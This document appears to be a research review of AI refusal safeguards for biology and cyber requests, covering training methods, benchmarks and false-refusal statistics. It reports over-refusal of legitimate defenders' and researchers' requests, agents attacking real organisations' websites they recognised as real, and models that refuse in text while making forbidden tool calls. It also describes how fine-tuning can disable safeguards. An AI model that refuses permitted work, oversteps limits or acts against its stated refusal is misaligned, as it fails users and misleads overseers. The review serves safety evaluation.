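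$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l}\sum_{t} \lVert h_{\text{new}}^{l,t}(p_{\text{adv}}) - h_{\text{old}}^{l,t}(p_{\text{plain}})\rVert^2$$

averaged over pairs of plain and adversarial prompts. The sum covers every layer $l$ and every token $t$ in the ending that the two prompts share. This is usually about six tokens, most of them the template markers between the request and the answer, where Arditi and colleagues also recorded activations for their refusal vectors.

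In the two-number example of a refusal vector, the model refused when an activation scored above 2.3 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a plainly worded hazardous request has an activation of (4, 3), which scores 4.8, so the model refuses it. An adversarial version of the request has an activation of (2, 1), which scores 2.0, so the model answers it. The loss is the squared distance between the two activations, 2² + 2² = 8. Training reduces this loss by moving the adversarial version's activation towards the plain one's. Once its score rises above 2.3, the model refuses the adversarial version too, in its usual words.

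Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They used only about 100 pairs of prompts per model, plus 100 everyday instructions on which the activations were meant to stay the same. On HarmBench requests held back from training, the attack success rate was at most 4% in four of the five models. Attackers trained to defeat each specific model succeeded almost every time against the undefended models, but almost never against three of the defended ones. MMLU scores fell by a few points.

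Shah and colleagues then looked for a steering vector inside the trained safeguard. They took the activations at the closing tokens, subtracted the original model's from the trained model's, averaged the differences at each layer and scaled each result to length 1. They added this direction to the later layers of the original Qwen3-8B, which had received no safety training of this kind:

| Strength | Adversarial harmful requests | Benign requests |
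|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little change | Almost no false refusals |
| 5 | Many more refused than before | Almost no false refusals |
| 10 | Nearly all refused | About 21% refused |

One direction per layer can thus reproduce much of what the training does. The direction is also more selective than the difference-in-means vectors that made models refuse to discuss yoga, at least up to a strength of 5. But at the strength that stops nearly all harmful requests, it also makes the model refuse about a fifth of benign ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that such a direction could lead to a defence that needs no training, but they got theirs from a model that had already been trained this way.

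The method can only extend refusals that the model already makes. If the original model answers a plainly worded technical question about a pathogen, the loss trains it to answer the adversarial version too. This limitation could matter a lot in biology and cyber, because Epifantsev and colleagues found that technical hazard questions align only weakly with a refusal direction. Shah and colleagues tested general harms and did not report results for biology or cyber separately.

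Evidence is mixed on whether activations are a better training target than words. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) introduced the activation-based method and compared it with an answer-based version, which trains on the same pairs but uses the model's answer to the plain prompt as the target. In models without extended reasoning, the answer-based version defended better against adversarial wording, but the activation-based version had almost no effect on benign refusals. In the five reasoning models, the activation-based version generally defended better against attackers that adapted to it.

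The difference may arise because answer-based training covers the entire reasoning text, while activation-based training acts just before the reasoning begins. In Shah and colleagues' tests, models with activation-based training kept refusing even when the reasoning favoured compliance, whereas models with answer-based training often followed the reasoning.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained a model on conversations full of frustration and then measured refusals on 179 harmful requests. Answer-based training raised the refusal rate from 49% to 87%, while three activation-based versions lowered it to between 34% and 39%. The result doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, because the training data had nothing to do with safety, but it shows that constraining activations can weaken refusals as a side effect. Developers who train a model's activations for any purpose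 should measure its refusals again afterwards.

### Circuit breaking compared with filtered biology data

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is the most thorough test of durability. It compares circuit breaking with removing hazard-related biology from the training data. The team chose circuit breaking as the main alternative to data removal because a 2025 comparison by Che and colleagues had found that it resisted tampering better than other safeguards added after training. They also tested circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations during training to provoke unwanted output. Circuit breaking performed about equally well with and without this addition.

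The WMDP biology questions are easy to game, which makes lost knowledge harder to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a second test of 1,076 questions, in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options.

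| Condition | Which safeguard did better |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Circuit breaking, slightly |
| Answers scored one at a time | Filtering, slightly |
| Prompt with 16 solved examples | Circuit breaking |
| Automatically optimised adversarial prompts | Filtering, on average |
| Passage containing the answer supplied | Circuit breaking |
| Further training on hazard-related biology | Filtering, by a wide margin |
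| Further training on encyclopedia text | Filtering, by a wide margin |

Filtering and circuit breaking work about equally well as long as nobody trains the model further, and both had only minor effects on general knowledge. But when the models were trained on encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' hazard scores didn't change. A company that trains a downloaded model on its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking without intending to or noticing.

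This is probably because circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights and changes how the model processes it, so a small update can restore access. A filtered model has to learn the biology from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering was more than ten times as resistant. The tests measured knowledge of biology, so they don't show how long a trained tendency to refuse would last.

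O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a model trained on filtered data made it more resistant to prompts containing solved examples and to direct interference with its activations. Circuit breaking improved the model's resistance to further training only slightly, if at all.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing what the filter had removed with false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to contain errors, then trained the filtered models on the rewritten versions. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the hazard scores. They suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

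Circuit breaking takes less computation than filtering the training data, and a developer can add it to a finished model in less than an hour. The more elaborate filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but the developer has to apply it before training, so an existing model would have to be retrained from scratch.

How much durability matters depends on who can train the model. A provider that keeps its weights private controls all later training and, as Li and colleagues note, can apply unlearning immediately before serving the model. If a customer pays to fine-tune the model, the provider can reapply the safeguard afterwards and repeat the tests. No provider can do this for copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. Activation consistency training may be no more durable than circuit breaking, since Shah and colleagues say it is unclear how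 their models would behave after further fine-tuning.

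## Measuring refusals of biology requests

The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a specified set that a model declines. A model that declines every question about biology gets a perfect refusal rate on hazardous biology prompts, so testers also need to measure the false refusal rate, which is the share of allowed requests that the model declines.

Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the policy in force, which may allow a request from a verified virologist but not the same request from an anonymous user.

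### Why rare hazards make false refusals matter

Suppose a service receives 10,000 biology requests, one of them hazardous, and its model refuses 99% of hazardous requests and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it refuses about one hazardous request and 100 harmless ones, so about one in 101 refusals is correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is hazardous, and the model refuses a share $H$ of the hazardous requests and a share $F$ of the harmless ones, the share of refusals that are correct is

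$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

With one hazard in 10,000 requests and $H$ at 99%, the result depends almost entirely on $F$:

| False refusal rate | Refusals per 10,000 requests | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 50% |

Nearly everyone the first model refuses is a legitimate user. This doesn't prove that the model refuses too much, since one missed hazard could do far more damage than a hundred false refusals.

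Test sets contain a much larger share of hazardous prompts than real traffic does. On a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless prompts, 99% of the same model's refusals would be correct. It is therefore better to report $H$ and $F$ separately, so that operators can apply their own estimate of $\pi$. Some researchers combine the two rates into Youden's J, which is $H - F$. J is 0 for a model that refuses hazardous and harmless requests equally often, and 1 for a model that refuses every hazardous request and no harmless ones. The model in the example has a J of 0.98, even though only one in a hundred of its refusals in real traffic is correct.

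Small test sets also can't establish that a false refusal rate is very low. If a model answers all 144 harmless prompts in a test, its true rate could still be as high as about 2% (at 95% confidence). Anthropic's figure of 0.05% for its probe-based system came from a month of real traffic.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Researchers score responses in four main ways, which make different mistakes:

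| Method | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching phrases | Stock wording such as "I cannot" | Misses unusual refusals and counts garbled text as help |
| Model as judge | Whether the answer contains what the user asked for | Depends on the judge and its instructions |
| Expert grading | Whether the content is accurate and hazardous | Slow and expensive |
| Detecting blocks | A stop code or fixed notice from the provider's system | Only finds blocks that the provider labels |

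Phrase matching can work well on ordinary refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a panel of three judge models on a sample of 150 prompts. The two methods agreed on 97.3% of the prompts, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase matcher missed.

Searching for common refusal phrases is less suitable for steered models. Cheng and colleagues used this method only for harmless prompts. They used a safety classifier for harmful ones, because a steered answer can be safe without containing any of the usual phrases. Wang and colleagues had a judge model assess whether each steered answer was coherent as well as whether it was a refusal, which helps separate refusals from text that the steering has garbled.

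A judge model can also take the question into account. In *BioTIER*, a test of biology refusals, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had three small language models vote on whether each response contained the specific content the user requested. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, while a response that gave only generic information instead counted as a refusal. The three judges reached consensus on about 96% of responses, which shows that the scoring is fairly consistent, although judges can agree and still be wrong.

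These measurements don't show whether an answer would help anyone, because a model may answer a hazardous question confidently and get it wrong. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the share of hazardous prompts answered as an upper limit on the information a user could get. Judging the content requires experts, but in these studies they mostly write the prompts and check disputed labels rather than grade every answer.

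*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested whether language models could do this grading. Mahato made controlled changes to answers, such as adding or deleting text, and checked whether three families of judge models moved their scores in the right direction. They did so 36% to 59% of the time, below the 90% he had required in advance. In a follow-up, judges did better when they assessed one criterion at a time and chose from ordered categories, but Mahato doesn't claim that this validates them as graders of biological content.

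Multiple-choice tests cannot replace any of the four methods. Epifantsev and colleagues sorted WMDP questions by how often a model refused them in open-ended form. The models answered the multiple-choice versions correctly about as often for questions they usually refused as for questions they never refused.

Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether choosing a letter competes with refusing by disabling the ten attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, the probability that it began its response with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

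### Separate scores for hazardous and permitted biology

BioTIER is the broadest of the biology tests. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody, apart from specially vetted biosecurity testers |
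| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everybody |

The first two tiers form BioTIER-refuse, where the score is the share of prompts that a model declines. The third tier forms BioTIER-permit, where the score is the share it answers, so the false refusal rate is 100% minus that score. The third tier has 24 themes, ten of which were deliberately chosen to be close to the boundary with the first two tiers, such as general questions about biosafety.

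Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER-refuse, and most answered more than 98% of the permitted prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most hazardous prompts but also had the most false refusals, answering only 76.3% of permitted prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of hazardous prompts and answered 78.7% of permitted ones. Other Claude models answered 86% to 89% of permitted prompts. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had most of their false refusals in themes close to the boundary between permitted and hazardous requests, so these results overstate how often the models would refuse ordinary biology questions.

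Nearly all developers also share a gap in refusals, which the averages don't show. One hazardous theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. An operator who calibrates a gate by imitating existing models' refusals would probably reproduce this gap.

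Strict refusals in one model also do little if another model answers. The most permissive model answered 95% of the hazardous prompts, and only ten of the 398 prompts got consistent refusals from every model. (Consistent here means at least seven refusals in ten attempts.)

BioTIER's permitted prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, so a safeguard could score well on precision partly by reacting to length and style. Sparse-autoencoder and prompt-injection detectors have learned such shortcuts. BioTIER also uses single English questions without adversarial wording, so a high score doesn't show that refusals withstand determined attempts to bypass them.

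### Scores that change after release

A model's score can change even if nobody announces a new version. Marshall and colleagues tested four models again on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and scoring:

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | Hazardous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

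The share of permitted prompts that each model answered changed by about two percentage points or less, so Gemini's improvement had little effect on legitimate users, at least on these prompts. In the first run, all of Gemini's refusals were in the text of its answers, but in July nearly all were blocks from Google's system. Google most likely added or tightened a separate filter and left the model's own tendency to answer largely unchanged.

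SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, began testing models regularly and published its first results in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of permitted prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of hazardous ones. This fits Anthropic's statement that it has been reducing false alarms from its classifiers. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. SecureBio traced both changes to how often the provider's system blocked a request. Results for most other models stayed steady.

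A researcher who compares a steered open model with a commercial one should report the test date and count blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. Otherwise, the results may compare a steering vector with a filter that the provider could soon change.

### Requests that differ only in their biological target

RefusalBench reduces the problem of differing styles by matching its prompts. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three that share a task but differ in its target. In one group, all three prompts request the design of a protein that binds tightly to another protein. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. Weidener and colleagues gave each prompt to 19 models, five times each.

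Overall refusal rates were a poor measure of whether a model distinguishes between these targets. In the table, J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
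| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most, but it refused benign targets almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusals and first by J. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, refusals of benign prompts more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100%.

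The models rank differently by J on BioTIER. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 94.1% of the hazardous prompts and answered 86% to 89% of the permitted ones, for a J of at least 0.80. Grok 4.20's J was between 0.75 and 0.78 on its first run. Protein design is a narrow part of biology, so neither test shows which model is better calibrated in general.

The ranking also depends on which requests should be refused. Weidener and colleagues assign a prompt to the dual-use tier if its target is a toxin or comes from a regulated or especially dangerous organism. But a protein that binds a toxin might be the start of an antidote. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes a request to design peptides that bind a cobra toxin and classifies it as routine because it resembles published work on antivenom. Refusing such a request would count as a success in RefusalBench but as an obstacle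 to legitimate research in BioSecBench-Refusal.

For a less debatable measure, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 more prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no research justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use prompts. Its J would be 0.92 if the explicitly harmful prompts replaced the dual-use tier. Gemini evidently can identify blatant requests but is permissive with ambiguous ones, which may be what Google intended.

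### Partial answers

A two-way score also does not distinguish a full answer from a cautious, incomplete one. The judges in RefusalBench sorted responses into five classes: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied fully with only 16% of dual-use prompts and partially with 64%, where it left out substantial parts of the answer and added caveats. DeepSeek R1 never refused a dual-use prompt but complied only partially with 36%.

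Nine of the 18 frontier models showed a pattern like this, refusing fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially complying with at least a tenth. The judges recorded a safety concern as the reason for about a third of their partial answers. Partial compliance can be a sensible way to help an honest user while withholding the most dangerous detail, but it can also provide that detail with a warning, and graders can only distinguish the two by assessing the content.

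The study defines "refusal" in two ways. In the methods section, it includes direct refusals and unusable responses, but in the results, it includes direct and indirect refusals. The choice of definition changes some models' refusal rates. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate on dual-use prompts is 42% by the second definition but would be 31% by the first.

The system prompt can affect refusal rates even more. In a smaller test, Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. Testing a steered model under a single system prompt could therefore give a misleading result.

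### Agents and hazards that the request doesn't mention

An agent can open files, run software and take many steps to finish a task, so the wording of a request may reveal little about its risk. BioSecBench-Refusal has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. The fictional tasks read like ordinary laboratory work, and the hazard becomes apparent only when the agent analyses the attached biological data.

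Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. The two rates had a 0.91 correlation, so combinations that refused more concealed hazards generally refused more routine tasks too.

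Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the agent had examined the data. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly react to words such as "pathogen", which are common in the routine tasks but which the concealed-hazard tasks were written to avoid.

When told to judge whether each task raised a biosecurity concern, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected about 15% to 20% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they were given only the task. The gain is small and based on the few runs that the filters let through.

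Wintermute and colleagues accept that a cautious developer might reasonably decline some of the routine tasks, so refusals of these tasks don't measure only false refusal. The rates may also be slightly too low, because about a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced no usable output and the researchers counted these as not blocked.

Concealed hazards would also be difficult for gated steering. A gate that checks only the original request, as conditional activation steering does, has nothing hazardous to detect. A gate that keeps reading activations while the agent works could do better, but only if those activations come to represent what the data mean.

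### Which component did the refusing

When a provider's filter and an added safeguard both act on a request, the final refusal rate doesn't show what the added one contributed. Mahato separates them with simple accounting. Let $P$ be 1 if the provider blocks a request and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be 1 if the added safeguard intervenes on a request that reaches it. The final outcome is

$$I = P + (1-P)D$$

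The selectivity of the whole system is the average of $I$ over hazardous prompts minus its average over harmless prompts. The same calculation with $P$ gives the provider's selectivity, and subtracting that from the whole system's selectivity gives the added safeguard's contribution. The equation also shows that an added safeguard cannot reduce false refusals below the provider's rate, because it never receives requests that the provider has already blocked.

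Mahato applied this to Claude Opus 4.5 with two added safeguards, one based on a moderation model and the other on rules about the text. He first used the 47 matched groups from RefusalBench, then 104 new pairs of benign and adversarially framed biology prompts. The table shows how many prompts each system stopped or altered.

| System | RefusalBench dual-use, of 47 | RefusalBench benign, of 47 | New hazardous, of 104 | New benign, of 104 |
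|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | 47 | 21 | 92 | 31 |
| With moderation model | 47 | 23 | 92 | 42 |
| With text rules | 47 | 21 | 95 | 31 |

Both combined systems look selective, but their results include requests the provider had already blocked. On the RefusalBench prompts, the provider had blocked every dual-use request, so the added safeguards could not stop any more, and the moderation model's only effect was to intervene on two more benign prompts. On the new pairs, the moderation model affected eleven more benign prompts and stopped no additional hazardous ones in total, while the text rules stopped three more hazardous prompts without affecting any more benign ones. Neither combined system met Mahato's limit of 20% on benign interventions.

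"Uplift" in Mahato's title means a change in benchmark results. He did not measure whether anybody became more able to do harm, and his results come from one provider's model at particular dates. His accounting still applies directly to steering. If an operator puts a steered model behind an input classifier and reports that the system stops 95% of hazardous requests, steering may be responsible for stopping all of those requests or none of them. Running the same prompts with steering switched off would show how much it contributes.

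### Prompt format, answer length and internal features

Steering research usually uses small open models, whose refusals can depend heavily on the test set-up. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a project built largely over one hackathon weekend, tested five such models on 75 biology prompts. Gemma 4 E2B refused 65 of the 75 prompts with its standard chat template and none without it. When DeLeeuw limited answers to 80 tokens, neither Gemma 4 E2B nor the older Gemma 2 2B refused any of the prompts.

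Gemma 2's responses also depended on how the prompts were worded. It hedged on all 22 of the riskiest prompts when they described a type of request instead of making one. When given 100 explicit requests, it refused 67 and answered 33.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Another table in the same paper gives only 16 refusals for Gemma 4, with a limit of 150 tokens. The shorter limit might account for the difference, but DeLeeuw doesn't explain it. A software fault had also labelled 29 of Gemma 2's 75 responses as refusals, which he corrected by returning to phrase matching. The published examples of the riskiest prompts are mild. One concerns how the properties of airborne pathogens affect public-health planning, which a model could reasonably answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 95% of the riskiest prompts but also 83% of the benign ones, so its high refusal rate doesn't show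 that it distinguishes between them well.

DeLeeuw also tried to measure whether a refusal matches what happens inside the model. He used sparse autoencoders and grouped their features into five categories, including refusal and hazard-related vocabulary. The divergence score is

$$D = 1 - \cos(f,\; T^{\top}s)$$

Here $f$ lists how active each category was during the answer. The vector $s$ describes the visible response, for example as a refusal or a hedge, and the matrix $T$ converts $s$ into the feature activity that such a response should produce. A low score means that the features match the visible response. A high score for a refusal would suggest that hazard-related features stayed active while the model declined, which phrase matching and judge models can't detect. In principle, the score could identify refusals that a small change of wording would undo.

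The evidence that the score works is weak. On Gemma 4, it averaged 0.896 for the 59 answers and 0.249 for the 16 refusals, with no overlap. But the formula includes the response's label, so the two groups could separate even if the features were the same in both. The very small standard deviations within each group (0.001 and 0.004) suggest that the features hardly varied between prompts.

For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw fitted $T$ on the same 75 prompts that he used to test it. When he fitted it on prompts with different framing, the order of the risk tiers reversed. Many of the features he selected turned out to respond to general technical vocabulary. He presents the scores as preliminary, and he did not test whether a high score predicts that a refusal will fail.

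In Gemma 2, refusal-related features were active on 82 of 100 benign biology prompts that the model still answered. If those features respond to biology in general, a gate built from them would mostly detect whether a request is about biology.

### Steered models on expert-written prompts

No published study appears to have tested a steered model on BioTIER or similar expert-written, open-ended biology prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues came closest when they added their refusal direction on open-ended and multiple-choice WMDP questions, but they did this only to check that the direction behaved as expected and did not measure how well it separates hazardous biology from legitimate work. The sparse-autoencoder studies used multiple-choice questions, and PatchBench pooled its weapons requests with requests about cyber, crime and fraud.

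The evidence for selective steering in biology therefore comes from other kinds of request. Researchers could start testing it on biology requests without special access, because the 141 main prompts in RefusalBench are public. They could run an open model on the matched groups of prompts with no steering, constant steering and gated steering, and record partial answers and garbled text separately from refusals. BioTIER would be a harder test based on a clearer policy, and AI developers and biosecurity researchers can request access from SecureBio.

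## Measuring refusals of cyber requests and of agents' actions

A refusal test for biology can label many prompts by their target, as RefusalBench does. Cyber prompts are harder to label, because defenders and attackers often need the same output, and a prompt can't prove that the system's owner has given permission. Some models ask for proof, but *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) points out that users could easily forge it.

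Agents also do much of the work in cybersecurity. They act through tool calls, which are structured instructions that other software carries out, such as to run a command or query a database. An agent can do harm through a tool call without writing anything hazardous to the user, so a tester who reads only its messages can miss it.

### Rating a request by its content

The framework by Linder and colleagues lets testers label a cyber request without knowing who sent it. Experts rate the request on five dimensions, assuming that the model complies fully and correctly. In one example, a user asks the model to review the settings of an organisation's domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The model should suggest settings that protect better against forged records and forged email, or explain the tradeoffs if it is unsure.

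| Dimension | Range of ratings | This request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an attack that the model would perform | None to full automation | None or almost none |
| Harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic | Medium |
| Expertise in the answer | Non-expert to expert | Practitioner (about 3 to 10 years' experience) |
| Benefit to defenders | Negligible to essential | Significant |
| Frequency among legitimate users | Extremely rare to extremely common | Quite uncommon |

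An answer that shows more expertise gives more help both to an unskilled attacker and to a defender without a specialist.

The ratings alone don't determine whether the model should refuse. Linder and colleagues give three example policies. The strictest allows only low-risk requests with at least moderate defensive benefit, so it disallows this one, even though the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. The other two allow it, so a refusal would be correct under the strictest policy and a false refusal under the others.

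Another request is to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about certain data transfers. It has the same ratings for harm, expertise and frequency, but a slightly larger contribution to an attack and a smaller benefit to defenders. Only the most permissive policy allows it.

The framework can also separate requests that standard lists of attack techniques put in the same class. For example, two prompts ask how to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a network device. The experts rated the Windows version as less harmful, less demanding and more common among legitimate users. Pairs like this would be useful for testing a steering gate, because a gate that reacts only to the technique would respond the same way to both.

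Linder and colleagues don't provide a way to rate requests automatically. A developer could train a separate probe for each dimension on experts' ratings, but Linder and colleagues suggest taking the frequency ratings from data on actual use. The framework's ratings also don't distinguish between a model explaining an action and carrying it out. They suggest adding this distinction, since an operator might permit a model to give advice but not to act.

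### False refusals of defenders' requests

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate security work, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders at a sanctioned event, so the researchers counted every refusal as a false refusal.

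The overall refusal rate was 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These models date from 2024, so the rates may not describe current ones. The differences between tasks were larger:

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
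| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues counted deflections and generic answers as refusals, along with outright refusals, and detected them by matching phrases. Some of these phrases could also occur in a helpful answer. For example, "potentially malicious" is an ordinary description of a suspicious file, so the measured refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high.

Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The phrase matcher had labelled half of them as refusals, while a majority of the three judged 35% to be refusals. Combined with the reported 80% agreement, these figures imply that 35 of the 100 responses labelled as refusals were not refusals, and that 5 of the other 100 were. Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds. That is likely true for tasks with many apparent refusals. It is less certain for the overall rate, because if a small share of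 the many apparent answers were actually refusals, they could offset the overcounting.

The zero for log analysis also comes partly from how requests were sorted. Each request went into the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis was checked last, so a request to search logs for signs of malware counted as malware analysis.

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they contain different requests, so some of the gap may reflect what the students were asking for. A classifier that used only attack-related words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.57 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The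 models therefore seem to have refused requests that were close in meaning to an attack, which include much of what defenders need to ask. A gate trained to imitate these refusals would make the same mistakes.

Models refused defenders more often when they said their work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, the defending team or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The first rate fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed these mentions. However, they describe rewriting the prompts that models had refused. If they didn't also rerun the prompts that models had answered, the rate could only fall, and part of the drop may be chance. They also emphasise a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten such requests.

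Campbell (2026) adds in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post about the study, that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage already under way. He argues that authorisation should reach the model as a signal from the system rather than as text in the prompt.

### Refusals that depend on the target

Jones and colleagues propose that an agent inspect a system before deciding whether to attack it, and they sort possible targets into three groups. The agent would always refuse offensive work against government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always agree to it against obvious practice targets. The agent would decide case by case about everything else, which includes most cybersecurity work today.

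Jones and colleagues tested eight models as agents on 20 web-security challenges, five times each. In one setting, the agents worked on simple practice pages that appeared under a real organisation's address. In another, they worked on real organisations' websites into which the researchers had inserted vulnerable pages. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | Practice pages refused | Real websites refused |
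|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |

All five models refused the harmless practice pages more often than the real websites. Jones and colleagues attribute much of the compliance on real websites to the wording of those tasks. Models often cited the authorisation stated in the task as a reason for going ahead. In Campbell and colleagues' study, however, such statements were associated with more refusals. Claims of permission may therefore increase or decrease refusals, which supports Linder and colleagues' decision to leave them out.

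Agents inspected the site and then refused, as Jones and colleagues wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs on the real websites. The agents often had enough information to refuse. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 after its first look at a site whether the site was real, it answered yes 85% of the time, yet it never refused. Jones and colleagues did not examine activations, but if a model's activations also distinguish real sites from practice ones, a gate that reads them after the inspection could trigger a refusal that the model would not make by itself.

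### From refusing in text to acting through tools

A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Cybersecurity was not one of the domains, but some of the violations, such as retrieving protected records without permission, are also common aims of cyber attacks.

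They wrote each request in three versions: plain chat, chat with five tools available, and the same tools with more pressure in the wording. Fixed rules then checked every tool call. In healthcare, for example, a call to look up a patient broke a rule if it also requested protected health information. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on benign requests. There were 384 harmful requests for each model:

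| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call when tools were available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% |

The last column counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't do well on it just by refusing more often. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe tool call for a request it had refused there. The prompts with tools also named the tools, so the difference between chat and tool use may come partly from the wording rather than the tools' availability.

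A model can refuse a request in text while attempting a forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models on mostly adversarial requests in six domains, including computer infrastructure. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 harmful requests in text but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases. Safety instructions made this less common but did not eliminate it in any model. Infrastructure was one of the two worst domains, and with a neutral system prompt, models avoided forbidden calls in only 21% of infrastructure runs on average.

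Gupta and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' activations. They computed a difference-in-means refusal direction from the chat prompts and measured how far each activation lay along it. In four of the five models, this value was lower when tools were available, and in all five a lower value made an unsafe call more likely. But restoring the value from the matching chat prompt eliminated only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models, compared with 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In every model, most of the reduction came from the model making no call at all.

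### Fewer calls and safer calls

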